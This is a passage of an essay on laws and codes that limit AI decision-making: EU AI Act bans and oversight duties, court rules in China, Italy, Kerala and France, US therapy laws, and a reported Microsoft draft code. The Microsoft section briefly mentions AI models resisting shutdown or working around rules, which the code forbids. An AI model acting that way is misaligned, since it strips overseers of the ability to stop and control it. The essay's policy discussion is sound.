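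The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One forbids using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Another forbids social scoring, where a system rates people by their behaviour or character and they are then treated badly in an unrelated part of life, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate. A third forbids AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

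The Act's preamble bases the ban on crime prediction on the presumption of innocence, and says that people should always be "judged on their actual behaviour". A more accurate program would not meet that objection, so this is a principled limit. The objection resembles Loomis's complaint that his score described a group and not him. But the preamble objects to a kind of evidence, and the same objection would apply to a detective who predicted crimes from people's personalities. The Act does not cover the detective because it regulates only AI. A tool like COMPAS, which also uses a defendant's criminal record, would probably be classed as high-risk rather than banned.

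The preamble justifies limits on emotion recognition partly by citing doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does so inconsistently. Better science could weaken that reason, but it would not change the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which the preamble also cites.

Makers of high-risk systems must design them for effective human oversight, so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to trusting them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Whoever uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone from their face or other bodily features, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory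 work can fall outside the high-risk category unless they profile people.

These duties cover much that Article 22 misses, since they apply even when the machine only advises. But a person still doesn't have to make the decision, and the studies Green collected give reason to doubt that people can supervise as well as the Act requires.

They also do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the governments gave final approval in June, and Cornelißen says the delay became law in July.

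### Rules for judges

Judges and therapists were the two roles that Weizenbaum most wanted to keep from computers, and some of the strictest rules concern them.

In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court said that AI must not replace judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. Courts may use AI output only as a reference, and judges must make every ruling and bear responsibility for it. Judges and other users may refuse AI's help or stop using it at any time.

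The phrase about the level of technology makes this an unusually explicit limit of principle, and the argument behind it is about responsibility. But the opinion also promotes AI in courts, including software that warns when a ruling departs from rulings in similar cases. A judge who has to explain every ruling that triggers a warning may find it easier to rule in line with those cases, and the limit would then protect the judge's formal role more than the judge's own judgment.

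Italy enacted a similar rule in Law 132 of September 2025. Where courts use AI, the judge alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what order to make. This is more precise than reserving "the decision" for the judge, because it lists the steps that lead to a ruling. A judge who adopted a machine's assessment of the evidence without examining it would seem to break the law, even if the final order was the judge's own.

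In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred the lower courts it supervises from using AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment under any circumstances, because responsibility for these decisions lies fully with the judges. Its policy allows approved AI tools for other work, such as translation, under human supervision.

The French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a decision about someone's conduct, even in part, on an automated profile of their personality. Officials and private companies could use such a profile as long as it was not the sole basis for the decision. Most later laws dropped this distinction, but the French rule for courts survives in an updated form. It would go further than a ban on delegation, since it would stop even the judge in Loomis's case from giving a personality score a little weight.

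### Rules for therapists

Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Under the act, nobody may offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, such as keeping records, but they need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes sessions. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves the plan. The penalty for a violation can reach $10,000.

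The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Someone in Illinois can therefore still discuss their depression with a general-purpose chatbot, as long as nobody offers it as treatment.

The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. That concern might not apply to a future program, but the Act provides no way to show that a program is well qualified. Even if a program passed all the usual medical tests, as McCarthy wanted for computer therapy, it would still be illegal in Illinois because only a person can hold the licence. However good the evidence for such a program, legislators would have to change the law to allow it.

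Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier, forbidding companies to offer AI specifically programmed to provide mental health care. Later laws have tended to be narrower. Since January 2026 California has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, and since July Tennessee has barred companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional. These two laws forbid deception, which was part of Montemayor and colleagues' objection to empathic AI, but still allow companies to offer a program that is clearly identified as AI.

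### Microsoft's draft code

Companies can also write limits into the machines themselves. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

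The argument here is Moor's warning that delegating a decision also delegates control. The code tries to let people delegate decisions while keeping control, and it would hold however capable the model became. But being able to stop a machine is different from making the decision. A court could let one of these models sentence a thousand people without ever using its power to switch the model off.

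The code doesn't yet bind any model. Microsoft has not used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The company could later change the code without a parliament's approval.

### Exclusion, review and emotion

Most of these rules close some decisions to machines and open others on condition that a person can step in:

| Rule | Closed to machines | Open to machines, with a human role |
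|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions outside the three exceptions | Decisions within the exceptions, with human intervention on request |
| British replacement for Article 22 | Most significant decisions that use sensitive data | Other significant decisions, with human intervention on request |
| EU AI Act | Crime prediction from profiling alone, social scoring, reading emotions at work or in education | High-risk uses, under human oversight from December 2027 |
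| Chinese and Italian rules for judges | The ruling itself | Help for a judge who makes the ruling |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapeutic decisions and conversations | Treatment plans that a professional approves |
| Microsoft's draft code | No particular kind of decision | Tasks that people can stop |

Only the rules for judges and therapists reserve a whole role for people. These rules could be strict partly because courts and clinics already have licensed or appointed people to do the work, whereas a ban on automated credit checks would require banks to hire staff to do the checks.

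These laws deal with emotion mainly by restricting machines from reading it. The AI Act bans using AI to infer workers' and students' emotions, and Illinois bars therapists from using it to detect their clients' emotions. Article 22 and the Italian law on judges contain no rule on whether the person who decides must feel anything. Yet Shany found that people who argued for a right to a human decision often appealed to dignity and to machines' lack of empathy, so concern about empathy influenced the debate but did not enter most of the laws.

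Illinois's Act on AI in therapy comes closest to requiring that a therapist feel empathy. Its definition of therapeutic communication includes offering empathy to someone in distress, which AI may not do as part of therapy. But the state checks only whether therapists are licensed, so a licensed therapist who feels no empathy for clients can still comply.
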